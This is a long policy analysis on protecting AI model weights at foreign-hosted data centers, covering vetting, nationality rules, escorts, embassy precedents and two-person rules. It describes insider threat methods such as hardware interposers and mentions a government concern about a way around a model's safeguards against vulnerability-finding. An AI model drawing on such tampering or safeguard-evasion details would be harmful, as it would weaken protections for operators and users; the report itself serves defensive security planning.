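One model for vetting is the US government's process for deciding who may see classified information. The Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), usually called SEAD-4, list 13 criteria, including allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, finances, alcohol, drugs, criminal conduct and past handling of protected information. Officials consider a person's whole life, good and bad, and resolve any doubt against the applicant.

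Unlike paragraph 18, SEAD-4 addresses the kind of pressure that worries an operator in Abu Dhabi. Its section on foreign influence covers property and business interests in another country, conduct while living abroad that leaves a person open to coercion, and relatives and friends abroad through whom a government could pressure someone. It applies to friendly countries as well as hostile ones, although officials consider which country is involved.

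Almost every local employee would raise concerns under this section. Emiratis would because their families and property are mostly in the UAE, and so would an American who has lived in Abu Dhabi for ten years and has a spouse and an apartment there. SEAD-4 lets officials excuse foreign ties if the person is unlikely ever to have to choose between the two countries, or has deep and long-standing loyalties in the United States. Few of the people who apply to repair servers in Abu Dhabi could show either, so nearly all of them would fail the test and an operator couldn't use it to choose among them.

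An operator can still use SEAD-4's more ordinary criteria, such as heavy debt, lies on an application and a history of mishandling confidential files, which matter in any country. But SEAD-4 explicitly relies on applicants telling the truth about themselves, and an applicant prepared by an intelligence service will lie consistently.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, the March 2026 draft from an industry group called the SL5 Task Force, adapts the clearance system for private companies. It assigns each position one of five sensitivity levels, based on the position's access to protected models and security-critical infrastructure. Everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", a questionnaire modeled on the form for US clearance applicants. At the third level, employees must also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. At the top two levels, the company interviews the applicant and people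 who know them. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

Anyone who enters the protected area without an escort needs the highest level of vetting. A technician who replaces power supplies there would therefore go through the same checks as an engineer entrusted with the model weights. That is right, given what a technician can do with an open server, but it would be expensive at a site with hundreds of technicians. Managers and personnel staff would also need a high level of vetting because they control the badges.

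The questionnaire looks like the government's, but a private employer can check the answers only against sources it may lawfully use, which don't include intelligence files. The task force doubts that private vetting will be enough against the most capable states and suggests that companies may need the government's help. It also lists as an open question how to screen non-US citizens and staff at international offices, who make up most of the workforce at a data center in the Gulf.

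### Whether American help reaches staff abroad

In June 2026 President Trump ordered several agencies, including the Pentagon and the National Security Agency, to set up partnerships with willing companies within 120 days to help secure the most advanced American AI. These partnerships "may include" help with vetting staff, according to the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The same passage offers better security for "our Nation's data centers", which most naturally means those in the United States. The memorandum does not mention foreign employees abroad, which leaves open whether the partnerships could help with them.

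Such help could be valuable because US intelligence agencies may already know that an applicant has worked for an Emirati service, and the operator has almost no other way to find out. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, an analysis of foreign researchers at American labs, proposes that the government keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation about access.

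This arrangement would carry a risk in Abu Dhabi that it doesn't carry in San Francisco. The operator would be giving American intelligence agencies a list of UAE residents and their relatives and contacts. Emirati prosecutors might well call that espionage, and the local personnel manager who sent the list would be the easiest person for them to arrest. Headquarters could send the names instead, but someone in the UAE would still have collected them.

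US arms-export rules already include a way to screen foreign employees in their own countries. Just Security explains that a foreign company can give certain foreign employees access to American defense technology if the host government has cleared them. Otherwise, the company can screen them for "substantive contacts" with particular countries, such as regular travel there, continuing business ties or contact with those countries' agents. These questions are more useful than the ones in paragraph 18 because they cover a person's present life as well as past jobs.

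A data center operator could copy the questions and also ask about the host state's security agencies. Relying on host-government clearance would be a mistake if the host is the threat, since the Emirati government, for example, would almost certainly clear its own agent. If the threat is China, the host may be an ally and its clearance may be useful.

US embassies have long had to vet local staff without American records. Their security officers investigate applicants with the help of locally hired investigators and, when available, the host state's police records. An embassy can at least check the results against US intelligence files.

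### Privacy and employment law

The host state's law also limits what an operator may ask. The UAE's 2021 federal data protection law generally requires a person's consent before a company uses their data. It classes information about family, political opinions, religion and criminal records as sensitive. An interviewer who wants to know how an Emirati intelligence service might pressure an applicant has to ask about most of these things.

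Employees can withdraw their consent later, which could complicate repeated checks. If the operator wants security staff in Seattle to read the file, it must also meet the law's conditions for sending personal data abroad. Sites in the financial free zones of Abu Dhabi and Dubai come under separate data laws. By late 2025 the government had not published the regulations meant to fill in the federal law's details, so a cautious company would have had to guess at some of its duties.

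The federal law does not apply to personal data held by the security and judicial authorities, so an Emirati intelligence service can compile a file on a technician more freely than the technician's employer can.

UAE labor law prohibits discrimination on grounds including national and social origin. An operator that turned down applicants because they had relatives in the Emirati government might face a complaint. Even if it won, it would have revealed its concern to the authorities. Many operators would probably rather ask a vaguer question and accept a less useful answer.

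Other host countries also have strict rules. Under the European Union's data protection regulation, employers may generally process criminal records only where a specific law allows it. American law can also limit vetting. In California, an employer that commissions an investigative report on an applicant must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written permission and let the applicant request a copy. According to Just Security, Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these requirements can stop companies from checking for foreign influence. His reason was that a candidate should not see a counterintelligence assessment.

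### What a check can do for 1,000 applicants

Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs at a new data center and 10 of them have hidden ties to an intelligence service. The operator's vetting catches 60% of those 10 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 990. These figures are illustrative because nobody has published real ones for data center staff.

| | Hidden ties | No hidden ties | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
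| Applicants | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |
| Flagged | 6 | about 50 | about 56 |
| Passed | 4 | about 940 | about 944 |

About eight of every nine people flagged have no such ties. If the operator rejects all 56, it loses 50 honest applicants in a market already short of technicians. If it investigates them further, its investigators will spend most of their time clearing innocent people and may become less careful.

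The check reduces the share of people with hidden ties from one in 100 applicants to about one in 236 of those who pass. If the operator hires 300 people at random from those who pass, it can expect about one of them to have hidden ties.

But a catch rate of 60% is optimistic if the host state is backing the applicant. If its intelligence service has cleaned up its agents' records and prepared their answers, the check will flag them only as often as it flags honest applicants. With a 5% chance of flagging each of the 10 agents, it would catch 0.5 of them on average, and an operator might do as well by rejecting 5% of applicants at random.

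An entry check also can't find people who come under pressure later. Suppose that each year 1% of the 300 employees give in to a bribe or threat that began after they were hired. That makes three people in the first year, compared with the one whom the entry check missed at the start. Even a perfect entry check would have missed all three, because nobody had bribed or threatened them yet.

Repeating the checks would catch some staff who were compromised after they were first vetted. A guard who suddenly pays off a large debt may show up in a credit report, if the operator can get one. Repeat checks won't catch a technician who has agreed to help because an official threatened to cancel their work permit, since no money has changed hands and the permit is still valid.

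### Spies who passed

The US government has much better access to records than any private employer, but its vetting has missed both people who were already working for a foreign intelligence service and people who began spying after they were hired. Ana Montes had agreed to help Cuba before the Defense Intelligence Agency hired her in 1985, and she passed a polygraph in 1994. Robert Hanssen had been at the FBI for about three years when he first sold secrets to Moscow in 1979.

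Aldrich Ames joined the CIA in the 1960s and began spying for the Soviet Union in 1985. He passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991, although he had paid cash for a house that cost several times his annual salary. Under SEAD-4, officials may not act against someone only because a polygraph examiner judged the readings suspicious. The Montes and Ames cases are a reason for officials to be just as wary of relying on a passed test.

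Vetting can also turn up a warning that doesn't change the decision. Jack Teixeira, a member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, received a Top Secret clearance in 2021, even though local police had refused him a firearms permit because of remarks he made at school. He later posted classified documents online, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

These failures are famous partly because they are rare. Roughly four million Americans are eligible for access to classified information, and prosecutors charge only a handful with spying in a typical year. Vetting is probably part of the reason, since it turns away people with obvious problems and discourages others from applying. Its effect is hard to measure because nobody knows how many rejected applicants would have become spies, or how many spies remain undiscovered.

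### Hired under a false name

False identities can easily get through ordinary corporate hiring, as North Korea has shown on a large scale. Its IT workers apply for remote jobs under stolen or invented names and send their pay home. In July 2025 a US court sentenced Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman, to eight and a half years in prison for helping such workers get jobs at more than 300 American companies. She kept company laptops running in her home so the workers appeared to be in the United States. The scheme brought in more than $17 million.

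KnowBe4, a security training company, hired one of these workers in 2024 after four video interviews, a reference check and a background check. The background check found nothing wrong because it covered a real American whose identity the worker had stolen. KnowBe4 noticed only when the new employee's laptop began loading malware.

In December 2025 Amazon's chief security officer, Stephen Schmidt, said that the company had blocked more than 1,800 suspected North Korean applicants since April 2024. He also said that the number of such applications it detected had grown by an average of 27% per quarter that year. Amazon runs data centers in the Gulf, but Schmidt did not say how many of the applicants wanted jobs with access to servers.

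This method suits remote administrators better than guards or technicians, who have to turn up in person. But data centers use many contractors, and a contractor could send someone other than the person the operator approved. The operator can reduce this risk by examining the original passport and taking fingerprints at the interview, then matching the fingerprints to the person who arrives on the first day. It should do the same for contractors' staff rather than rely on the contractor's copies of their documents.

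North Korean workers steal American identities because their own government cannot issue American documents. The UAE can issue a real identity card and police certificate in a false name, and can arrange a reference from a state-owned company in the same name. An operator that checked each document with its issuer would be told it was genuine.

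## Nationality requirements and escorts

An operator that lets only Americans work on its servers avoids some of the weaknesses of vetting, because the UAE can't issue a US passport. The rule is also easy to audit and to explain to Congress. It is less clear how much safer it makes a site if all the staff, including the Americans, live in Abu Dhabi, where the UAE could still put pressure on them.

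### Four rules that sound alike

Companies and officials use phrases like "American staffing" for several different rules. A citizenship rule depends on a person's passport, while a residence rule depends on where the person lives or does the work. A clearance rule admits people a government has investigated and approved to handle secrets. An exclusion rule admits everyone except nationals of named countries, such as China or Iran.

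These rules can give opposite answers about the same person:

| Rule | Someone who would pass in Abu Dhabi | Someone who would fail |
|---|---|---|
| US citizens only | An American who has lived in the UAE for 20 years | A British engineer visiting from her home in Seattle |
| US residents only | The British engineer from Seattle | The American who has lived in the UAE for 20 years |
| US clearance holders only | A former US soldier with an active clearance | Most other Americans, and nearly everyone else |
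| No nationals of named countries | Emiratis, Indians, Filipinos and Americans | A Chinese citizen who grew up in Canada |

The term "US person", which is common in American contracts and export law, covers citizens, permanent residents, refugees, and people with asylum. To get a security clearance, a technician needs a federal agency to sponsor them for classified work and, with rare exceptions, must be a US citizen.

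### What a US passport changes

A nationality rule changes which governments can pressure an employee, and how hard. The UAE risks more by threatening an American than by threatening an Emirati or an Indian.

But Emirati police can arrest an American. In July 2022 they detained Asim Ghafoor, a Virginia lawyer who had once represented the murdered Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi, while he was changing planes in Dubai. A court had convicted him in his absence of money laundering, in a case he said he knew nothing about, and sentenced him to three years in prison. An appeals court replaced the prison term with a fine, and he went home in August, probably sooner than he would have without American citizenship.

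The UAE can also expel Americans or offer them money. Abouammo and Ding both worked for American companies in California when they passed on or copied confidential information, so requiring everyone to be American does not protect against bribery.

Citizenship is also a poor guide to how much a person has to lose in the host state. An American who arrives on a one-year contract can leave fairly easily. After ten years, the same person may have a local spouse, a mortgage and children in school, and will be much more frightened by an official's hint that they could lose their residence permit. Dual citizens are a special problem because many governments treat them purely as their own nationals and refuse US consular officers access to them.

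### Government clouds at home

US government customers have used nationality rules for years. Amazon built its GovCloud regions for sensitive US government work and runs them with US citizens on US soil. According to the investigative news organization ProPublica, the Pentagon requires people who work with its most sensitive unclassified cloud data to be US citizens, US nationals or permanent residents.

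In Virginia, the location makes the citizenship rule much more effective. Employees live under the jurisdiction of American police and courts, most of their relatives are out of a foreign government's reach, and the operator can easily call in the FBI. An operator that copied only the citizenship rule to Abu Dhabi would lack these advantages.

### When the United States is the foreign power

European governments and companies have a similar worry about the US government. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can demand data that an American company controls, even if the data is stored in Europe.

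Amazon opened the AWS European Sovereign Cloud in Brandenburg, Germany, in January 2026. It is separate from Amazon's other cloud regions, and German companies with their own managers run it. Amazon first promised that only EU residents would operate it, and later said it would gradually restrict the staff to EU citizens living in the EU. The change makes sense because customers fear US court orders. An American engineer living in Berlin satisfies a residence rule, but a US court can still order that engineer to testify or produce documents.

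Microsoft chose a lighter arrangement for its European sovereign cloud, announcing in June 2025 that staff living in Europe would control remote access to its systems. When an engineer elsewhere, such as in Seattle, needs access, a European resident in effect acts as an escort, approving the session and watching it in real time. The system also keeps a log that is hard to alter.

Neither arrangement settles what happens when a court orders the American parent company to hand over data. That same month, a French senator asked the legal director of Microsoft France whether he could guarantee, under oath, that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French consent, and he said he could not. Similarly, an Emirati court can order the operator's subsidiary in Abu Dhabi, rather than an American technician, to hand over data.

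If European customers can insist that no American touch their servers, an Emirati ministry may ask for the same thing. Microsoft and G42's Core42 already offer a sovereign cloud to Abu Dhabi's government. An operator could then have one hall where only Americans may work and another in the same building where its Emirati customer wants no Americans.

### The embassy in Moscow

US embassies have more experience than any company with keeping secrets in a building full of local staff. They employ tens of thousands of people from their host countries as drivers, clerks, electricians and visa assistants. But local employees don't work in the controlled areas where diplomats handle classified material, and cleared Americans build and guard those areas.

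An expensive failure in Moscow did much to shape these rules. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on terms for building new embassies in each other's capitals, and the United States let Soviet contractors build its embassy office building in Moscow. Construction began in 1979. The contractors cast many of the concrete parts in their own factories, without American supervision.

The Americans expected to find microphones and remove them once the building was finished. But they found that the KGB had put listening equipment inside the concrete columns and beams, so that parts of the structure worked as an eavesdropping system. In August 1985 the United States locked the Soviet workers out. The building stood unfinished for years while officials and Congress argued over whether to tear it down.

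In December 1991, as the Soviet Union was collapsing, the KGB's last chief, Vadim Bakatin, gave the American ambassador plans of the listening system. The Americans couldn't know whether the plans were complete. They eventually removed the top two floors, and American workers with security clearances built four new ones with materials shipped from the United States. The embassy moved in during 2000, 21 years after construction began. The reconstruction alone cost about $240 million.

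At Stargate UAE, G42 is building the data center and American companies are to run it, which resembles the original Moscow plan. Finished walls are hard to search, but an American operator could copy the solution eventually used in Moscow and leave most of the building as it is. A trusted crew could fit out one hall with its own cabling, doors and cameras, and the operator could keep the most valuable models there.

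The Moscow embassy also shows that foreign intelligence services can recruit cleared Americans. Clayton Lonetree, a Marine sergeant who guarded the embassy in the mid-1980s, began an affair with Violetta Seina, a Soviet woman who worked there as a translator. She introduced him to a KGB officer, and Lonetree gave the officer information about the embassy and its staff. He confessed in December 1986, and a court-martial convicted him in 1987. Seina could serve the KGB without entering the secure area herself because she could meet someone who had access to it.

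An embassy has legal protections that a data center lacks. Host-state police may not enter it without permission, its diplomats are immune from arrest, and it can bring in equipment under diplomatic seal. An embassy under pressure can also send a compromised employee home quickly. A data center's American technicians have no diplomatic immunity, so police in Abu Dhabi, for example, could stop one at the airport.

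### Why an escort has to understand the work

Where an operator can't replace local staff, it can have trusted people escort them. This helps only if the escorts can recognize a wrong step and are allowed to stop it.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology sets security standards for federal agencies. Its maintenance guidance requires repair staff who have no clearance or aren't US citizens to be escorted by people who are cleared and "technically qualified".

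That qualification matters in a server hall. Suppose a technician takes out a memory module, puts an interposer in the slot and fits the module on top. A guard acting as escort would see a technician changing memory, which is the work listed on the repair ticket, but a hardware engineer might notice that the module now sits too high.

### Microsoft's digital escorts

The best-documented case of escorting was remote. In July 2025 ProPublica revealed that Microsoft had used engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain Pentagon cloud systems, supervised by Americans it called "digital escorts".

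The escort arrangement grew out of the Pentagon's citizenship rule. Microsoft had engineers worldwide, with large operations in India, China and the European Union. Pentagon officials suggested that it hire Americans to maintain the government's cloud. Indy Crowley, the Microsoft manager who handled the talks, told ProPublica that the labor costs of doing so would have made the move to the cloud too expensive for the government, and that escorts were "the path of least resistance".

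When a system needed work, an engineer in China filed a ticket and an escort in the United States picked it up. The two met on a video call, where the engineer briefly explained the job, such as updating a firewall, and sent the commands. The escort copied them into the Pentagon's system. Microsoft could accurately say that the engineer had no direct access because an American typed or pasted every command.

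But many of the escorts couldn't tell what the commands did. "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell," one escort said of the engineers in China. In January 2025 Insight Global, a staffing company that supplied escorts, advertised a job that paid from $18 an hour. Applicants needed a Secret clearance, but technical skills were only "highly preferred" or "nice to have". The company's team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of requests a month from engineers in China.

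Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, said that if an engineer supplied a program called "fix_servers.sh" that actually did something harmful, the escorts "would have no idea". He still thought the arrangement was reasonable, because the engineers could disrupt only a limited set of systems and because escorting created "a recording and a witness". Pradeep Nair, a former Microsoft vice president, also pointed to the logs and the escorts' training, and called the remaining risk minimal. Microsoft said its other checks included an internal review of requests and automated reviews of code.

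This defense has some merit, because escorts and logs discourage people who fear being caught, and no one has publicly tied a breach to the program. But logs help only if someone who understands them reads them. An intelligence service might also accept that investigators will eventually find a malicious command, as long as it gets what it wants first.

More training for the escorts wouldn't have entirely fixed the problem. Microsoft used the foreign engineers because they knew the software better than anyone else available, and Erickson explained that only the people who work on a service may know how to repair it. Escorts who know little cost the least but also provide the least protection, and anyone who knew enough to supervise the engineers could have done much of the work instead.

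In Abu Dhabi the positions would be reversed, with the local technician at the machine and an American expert who could watch through a camera from another continent. The expert might understand the repair, but the technician's hands could block the view, and if something went wrong the expert could intervene only by voice. An escort standing beside the technician would see better, but if the escort lives in Abu Dhabi, the host state can put pressure on them too.

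### What Microsoft, the Pentagon and Congress changed

Within days of the report, Microsoft said it would stop using engineers in China for Pentagon systems. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that foreign engineers "from any country" should never maintain or access those systems. He opened an investigation into whether the engineers in China had done any damage and ordered an outside audit. In December, ProPublica asked the Pentagon about both inquiries and got no response.

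Microsoft had always said it told the government about the escorts, but its 2025 security plan for the Pentagon, which ProPublica obtained, did not mention China or foreign engineers. Microsoft also confirmed that it had used a similar arrangement in a cloud for other government customers. ProPublica reported that the company would not say whether it would keep using escorts.

The Pentagon rewrote its rules in September 2025, but they are less strict than Hegseth's words suggested. Foreign engineers may still work on its cloud if they come from "non-adversarial countries". Their escorts must be technically qualified in the particular code or system. According to ProPublica, the logs must name the escort and the person escorted, give that person's country of origin, and record the commands and settings. This is a good model for a repair log in Abu Dhabi, because an investigator would learn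 little from a bare record that "a technician" opened a server under supervision.

Congress went further in the annual defense policy law, which President Trump signed on December 18, 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025). Section 1692 bans people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from direct or indirect access to Pentagon cloud systems. The ban applies even when an American supervises them, according to GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025), a guide for government contractors. The Pentagon must also report to Congress on how well the controls work, first by June 2026 and then annually for three years.

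Accounts of the law disagree about whom it covers. GovWin IQ describes a ban on citizens of the listed countries. Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) describes a ban on people physically located in certain nations, and ProPublica also writes of people based there. A citizenship ban would stop a Chinese citizen who lives in Texas but not an American who lives in Shanghai, even though Chinese police can detain only the American. A location ban would do the reverse.

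An earlier House proposal, *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–8* (Stefanik, 2025), was much broader and would have kept out everyone who was not a citizen of the United States or an allied country. It also listed information that a person could learn about a system without seeing a customer's files, including the system's configuration, network layout, security controls and access logs. Escorts can do little to stop people from learning such things. A visiting engineer who spends a week under escort in a server hall will still learn where the cameras are and which doors people prop open.

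The 2025 law covers only the Pentagon's systems. An American company serving commercial customers from Abu Dhabi can still use any escorts or no escorts at all.

### Deemed exports

The deemed-export rule also depends on nationality, but it usually controls what people learn more than what equipment they handle. A technician from Manila can usually replace a circuit board without learning any controlled information, but an engineer who receives chip designs or the source code of certain software might learn some.

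The license exception in the July 2026 rule makes such releases easiest for UAE nationals, such as an Emirati engineer at Microsoft or Oracle. An Indian colleague may qualify because India is in Country Group A:5. A Filipino or Pakistani colleague would need another exception or a license. This order makes sense for trade policy because it follows Washington's trust in each government. But it is almost backward for an operator worried about the host state, because the person who can get the technology most easily is also the one whose whole family lives under Emirati jurisdiction.

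The exception also depends on the employer. The Federal Register notice approves G42 and Core42 to receive advanced chips but does not list them for this exception. An Emirati engineer could therefore be eligible at an American company and lose eligibility by moving to G42.

Chinese nationals have no comparable exception. An employer has to apply for a license for each person and keep that person away from the controlled work in the meantime. The application includes a résumé, which officials examine for the risk that the technology will end up elsewhere. Companies manage these restrictions through technology control plans, which set out who may see what and under which conditions. Defense contractors and chipmakers have used such plans for decades, according to Just Security. An operator in Abu Dhabi could add the host state's agencies to its plan, although US export law gives it no reason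 to.

### Looking at contacts as well as passports

The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the American rules for military technology, would affect a data center mainly if a customer stored something like weapons designs there. They are stricter than the commercial rules in many ways, but more sensible about nationality in one respect. Under Section 126.18, nationality alone does not bar a foreign company's employees who are dual nationals or come from a third country. An operator could borrow the section's "substantive contacts" questions for vetting.

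An operator that simply excludes Chinese nationals might turn away an engineer who left China as a child and still has a Chinese passport, but accept a British engineer who flies to Shenzhen every month and owns half a business there. A check on their contacts would raise more questions about the British engineer.

In the Gulf, the screening questions don't cover contacts with the UAE, so an Indian technician could meet an Emirati intelligence officer every week and still pass. Paragraph 18 of the old data center guidelines has the same weakness.

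### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

In June 2026 the Commerce Department briefly restricted access to two new AI models by nationality. On June 12, it told Anthropic that the company needed a license to release Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to any foreign person anywhere. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that night. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter. The government was worried about a possible way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the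 government's position. The firm described the order as the first known use of export controls of its kind.

The department withdrew the order on June 30. Lutnick said the department had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, Fortune (2026) reported. A group of American organizations had already regained access to Mythos 5 under a separate approval, according to *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access* (Mitchell, 2026).

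The withdrawal applied only to those two models, and the department could send a similar letter about another model at any time. According to Just Security, officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees of American AI companies from the most advanced models, but dropped the idea after the industry objected.

An order like this would be very hard to follow at a data center in Abu Dhabi, where nearly everyone who repairs the servers is probably a foreign person. The operator would have to ask its lawyers whether a technician who opens a machine holding the weights has received the model. If the weights were encrypted and the technician had no key, the operator would have a good argument that nothing had been released, but few companies would want to test that argument against the Commerce Department over a weekend. Most would turn the model off, as Anthropic did.

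An operator that already had an American crew for one hall could keep the model running there, at least for American customers. This gives operators a better business reason to have such a crew than any current staffing rule does.

### Discrimination law and hiring quotas

In the United States, an employer generally may not reject people because of their citizenship status unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. Companies that use export controls as an excuse for hiring only citizens can face legal action. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle the Justice Department's claims that its export-compliance checks had discriminated against immigrants with permission to work.

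Fewer of these protections apply abroad. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main US law on employment discrimination, covers American citizens who work for American companies in other countries, but not those companies' foreign employees there. An operator could probably prefer Americans for jobs in Abu Dhabi without violating Title VII, but it could not safely choose among Americans based on where their parents were born. An American technician who lost a posting because their family was Iranian or Emirati could sue in a US court.

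The UAE bans discrimination by national origin but makes an exception for measures that increase the employment of Emiratis. It makes no such exception for a foreign company that prefers its own nationals. Because of this and the hiring quotas for citizens, an operator can't openly staff a company in the UAE only with Americans. It would have to limit an Americans-only rule to a few technical jobs, give a security reason for each, and meet any quota in its other jobs.

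European law has similar limits. A German data center that hired only German citizens would conflict with the EU's rules on free movement of workers, which may be one reason Amazon refers to EU citizens.

### The price of an American crew

Companies don't publish what it costs to staff a data center with expatriates, but a rough estimate is possible. Take a 200-megawatt site, the size of Stargate UAE's first phase, with 20 technical posts staffed around the clock: 12 server technicians, two network technicians, four power and cooling engineers and two security analysts. A year has 8,760 hours, and an employee works about 1,800 of them after vacations, sickness and training. Each post therefore takes nearly five people, and the site needs about 100.

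A crew of 100 Americans would cost $27 million a year, or $270,000 a person. This assumes $150,000 for pay (including a premium for working abroad), $40,000 for housing, and $80,000 for insurance, payroll costs, flights, school fees, recruitment and training.

| Estimate | Posts filled around the clock | People | Cost per person | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12 | 60 | $200,000 | $12 million |
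| Middle | 20 | 100 | $270,000 | $27 million |
| High | 40 | 200 | $350,000 | $70 million |

If a local crew costs $60,000 a person, an American crew would cost about $21 million more a year under the middle estimate. That is very little for an AI data center. At $30,000 each, 70,000 chips would cost $2.1 billion, and the American crew would add about 1% of that each year. Crowley's claim that American staff were too expensive was about the engineers who maintain software for a worldwide cloud, a much larger group than the people who repair machines in one building.

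Finding the people is the harder problem. At the same ratio, the full 5-gigawatt campus would need 2,500 American technicians, engineers and analysts, who would have to leave a booming job market at home for a country that Iran attacked in 2026. An operator that couldn't fill the jobs might lower its standards, and a poorly vetted American with gambling debts is a worse choice than a well-vetted Indian who has worked at the company for ten years.

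Some of these problems would shrink if the crew rotated, as on an oil rig. Working 12-hour shifts for four weeks and then going home for four comes to almost 2,200 hours a year before training and sick leave, so the site would need no more staff than with ordinary contracts. Workers' families would stay in the United States, and the workers would have no mortgage or school place in Abu Dhabi to lose, although the police could still arrest them while they were there.

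A cheaper option is to use Americans only as escorts when someone opens a server. If the site has ten such repairs a day and each takes two hours, it needs 20 hours of escorting a day. Two escort posts staffed around the clock would cover this with time to spare, and would require about ten people and cost about $2.7 million a year. The escorts would have to be good hardware engineers, and they would get bored, but the operator would have a qualified American present when a technician could fit an interposer.

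### The case for hiring locally

Local hiring gives the operator a larger choice of skilled people. Many electricians, cooling engineers and server technicians from India, Pakistan and the Philippines have spent years at sites in the Gulf and know what dust and 45-degree heat do to equipment. They can often start within weeks. Someone who speaks Arabic and knows the fire inspector can also solve problems that would delay an American newcomer for a month.

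Local staff can also improve security. They notice when a contractor's story doesn't make sense or when a supposed cooling company has no other customers. An all-American crew would probably live in the same few apartment blocks, drink in the same hotel bars and be easy for Iran or any intelligence service to find. If the operator treats all non-Americans as suspects, its local employees have less reason to report a stranger's offer.

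The operator also needs the host state's consent. The UAE wants its citizens to learn how to run these data centers, so it probably would not want to spend billions on a campus that limits Emiratis to jobs like greeting visitors. It could easily object by denying work permits to the American technicians.

A hostile host government can take away local staff just as easily. In October 1986, during a round of expulsions, the Soviet government withdrew about 260 Soviet employees from the US embassy in Moscow and the consulate in Leningrad, and American diplomats had to do the cleaning and driving. In 2021 Russia banned the embassy from employing local people, and it had to dismiss 182 of them along with dozens of contractors. An embassy can run for a while with diplomats doing such jobs, but a data center that suddenly lost its cooling engineers might have to shut down the same day. An operator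 that hires locally therefore still needs a few people from elsewhere who know how to keep the data center running.

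## Two-person rules

Under a two-person rule, neither person may do certain things without the other. Unlike someone under escort, both have full permission to be in the server hall. The Missouri Office of Administration's *Separation of Duties*, a guideline for state agencies, gives the usual reason for such rules, which is that two authorized people are much less likely to conspire than one is to misbehave alone. That assumption is fair for clerks who might steal, but less reliable when a government is recruiting and both people live under its police.

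### Four versions of the rule

Operators use the name for at least four arrangements, and each stops something different.

A presence rule requires two people to be in the room together. It can stop a technician from secretly installing a device in a server, as long as the second person is watching and would recognize the device, but it doesn't protect against someone who logs in remotely.

A rack with a two-key lock opens only with keys or badges from two people, so someone alone in the hall at night can't open it. Once the door is open, though, either person can leave the other alone with the rack.

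With dual approval, software blocks a command, such as one to delete a log or release the key to a model's weights, until a second person approves it. The approver can be in another country, but sees only what the software shows and can't tell what anyone is physically doing inside a server.

In the version that takes the least staff time, a second person inspects the finished repair or reads the log the next morning, so they don't have to be present during the work. An inspection can catch a doctored server before it goes back into service, but if someone has stolen model weights, the operator only learns from the log what it has already lost.

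### What American standards ask for

Federal agencies and many companies choose their security measures from a catalog, NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*. It includes several controls for what NIST calls dual authorization:

- AC-3(2) covers privileged commands and any other actions the organization chooses.
- AU-9(5) covers moving or deleting audit records.
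- CM-5(4) covers changes to system components.
- MP-6(7) covers erasing storage media before disposal or reuse.
- CP-9(7) covers deleting or destroying backups.

These controls would suit a data center in Abu Dhabi well, but they leave many decisions to the operator. The NIST text reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization* lets each organization decide which commands need two people, so a company could name only one command that hardly anyone uses. NIST also tells organizations to consider emergencies, when waiting for a colleague could endanger people. A data center needs an exception for fires and leaks, but an insider who knows about it could set off a leak alarm to get around the two-person rule.

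NIST calls for two people to authorize a system change, both with the skill to judge whether it correctly implements the approved change, according to myctrl.tools' *CM-5(4) Dual Authorization*. Microsoft's digital escorts would not have met this skill requirement.

None of the five controls appears to be in the High baseline of FedRAMP, the program through which the US government approves cloud services. The data center guidelines that BIS issued in January 2025 asked for FedRAMP High and nine more NIST controls, such as continuous guards and attempts by testers to break into the building, but not dual authorization. An operator could have met every condition with technicians who worked alone. Those conditions have not applied since November 2026.

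FedRAMP High includes a weaker measure than a two-person rule, separation of duties (AC-5), according to The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5*, a comparison of security standards. Separation of duties divides a process among several people without requiring any two of them to act together. In its explanation of the control, in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, NIST recommends that security staff who administer access should not also administer audits. Microsoft's practice of letting one team approve access requests and then audit the access list seems to conflict with that recommendation.

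NIST has tougher requirements for contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. One, according to The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-172 3.1.1e*, is dual authorization for critical or sensitive operations. It would apply to a commercial AI model in Abu Dhabi only if a contract required it.

### One repair with two people

Suppose a server reports memory errors, and the operator requires two technicians on the job from the work order through the disposal of the old part. One does the repair, and the other is the partner.

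| Step | What the partner does | Does this add protection? |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the work order | Reads the server's own error log before agreeing | Yes, against an invented fault |
| Moving customers' work to other servers | Approves the command | Little, since software can do this alone |
| Collecting the spare part | Compares its serial number with the manufacturer's list | Yes, against a doctored part |
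| Entering the hall | Badges in too | No, the partner only watches |
| Opening the rack | Uses the second key | Yes, against opening it alone |
| Replacing the memory | Stands beside the technician | Only if the partner knows the work and keeps looking |
| Closing the server | Inspects and photographs the memory slots | Yes, this is the best chance to find an interposer |
| Returning the server to service | Confirms the inspection before the developer releases the key to the weights | Yes |
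| Disposing of the old part | Tests it, then sees it destroyed | Yes with the test; without it, the partner only watches |

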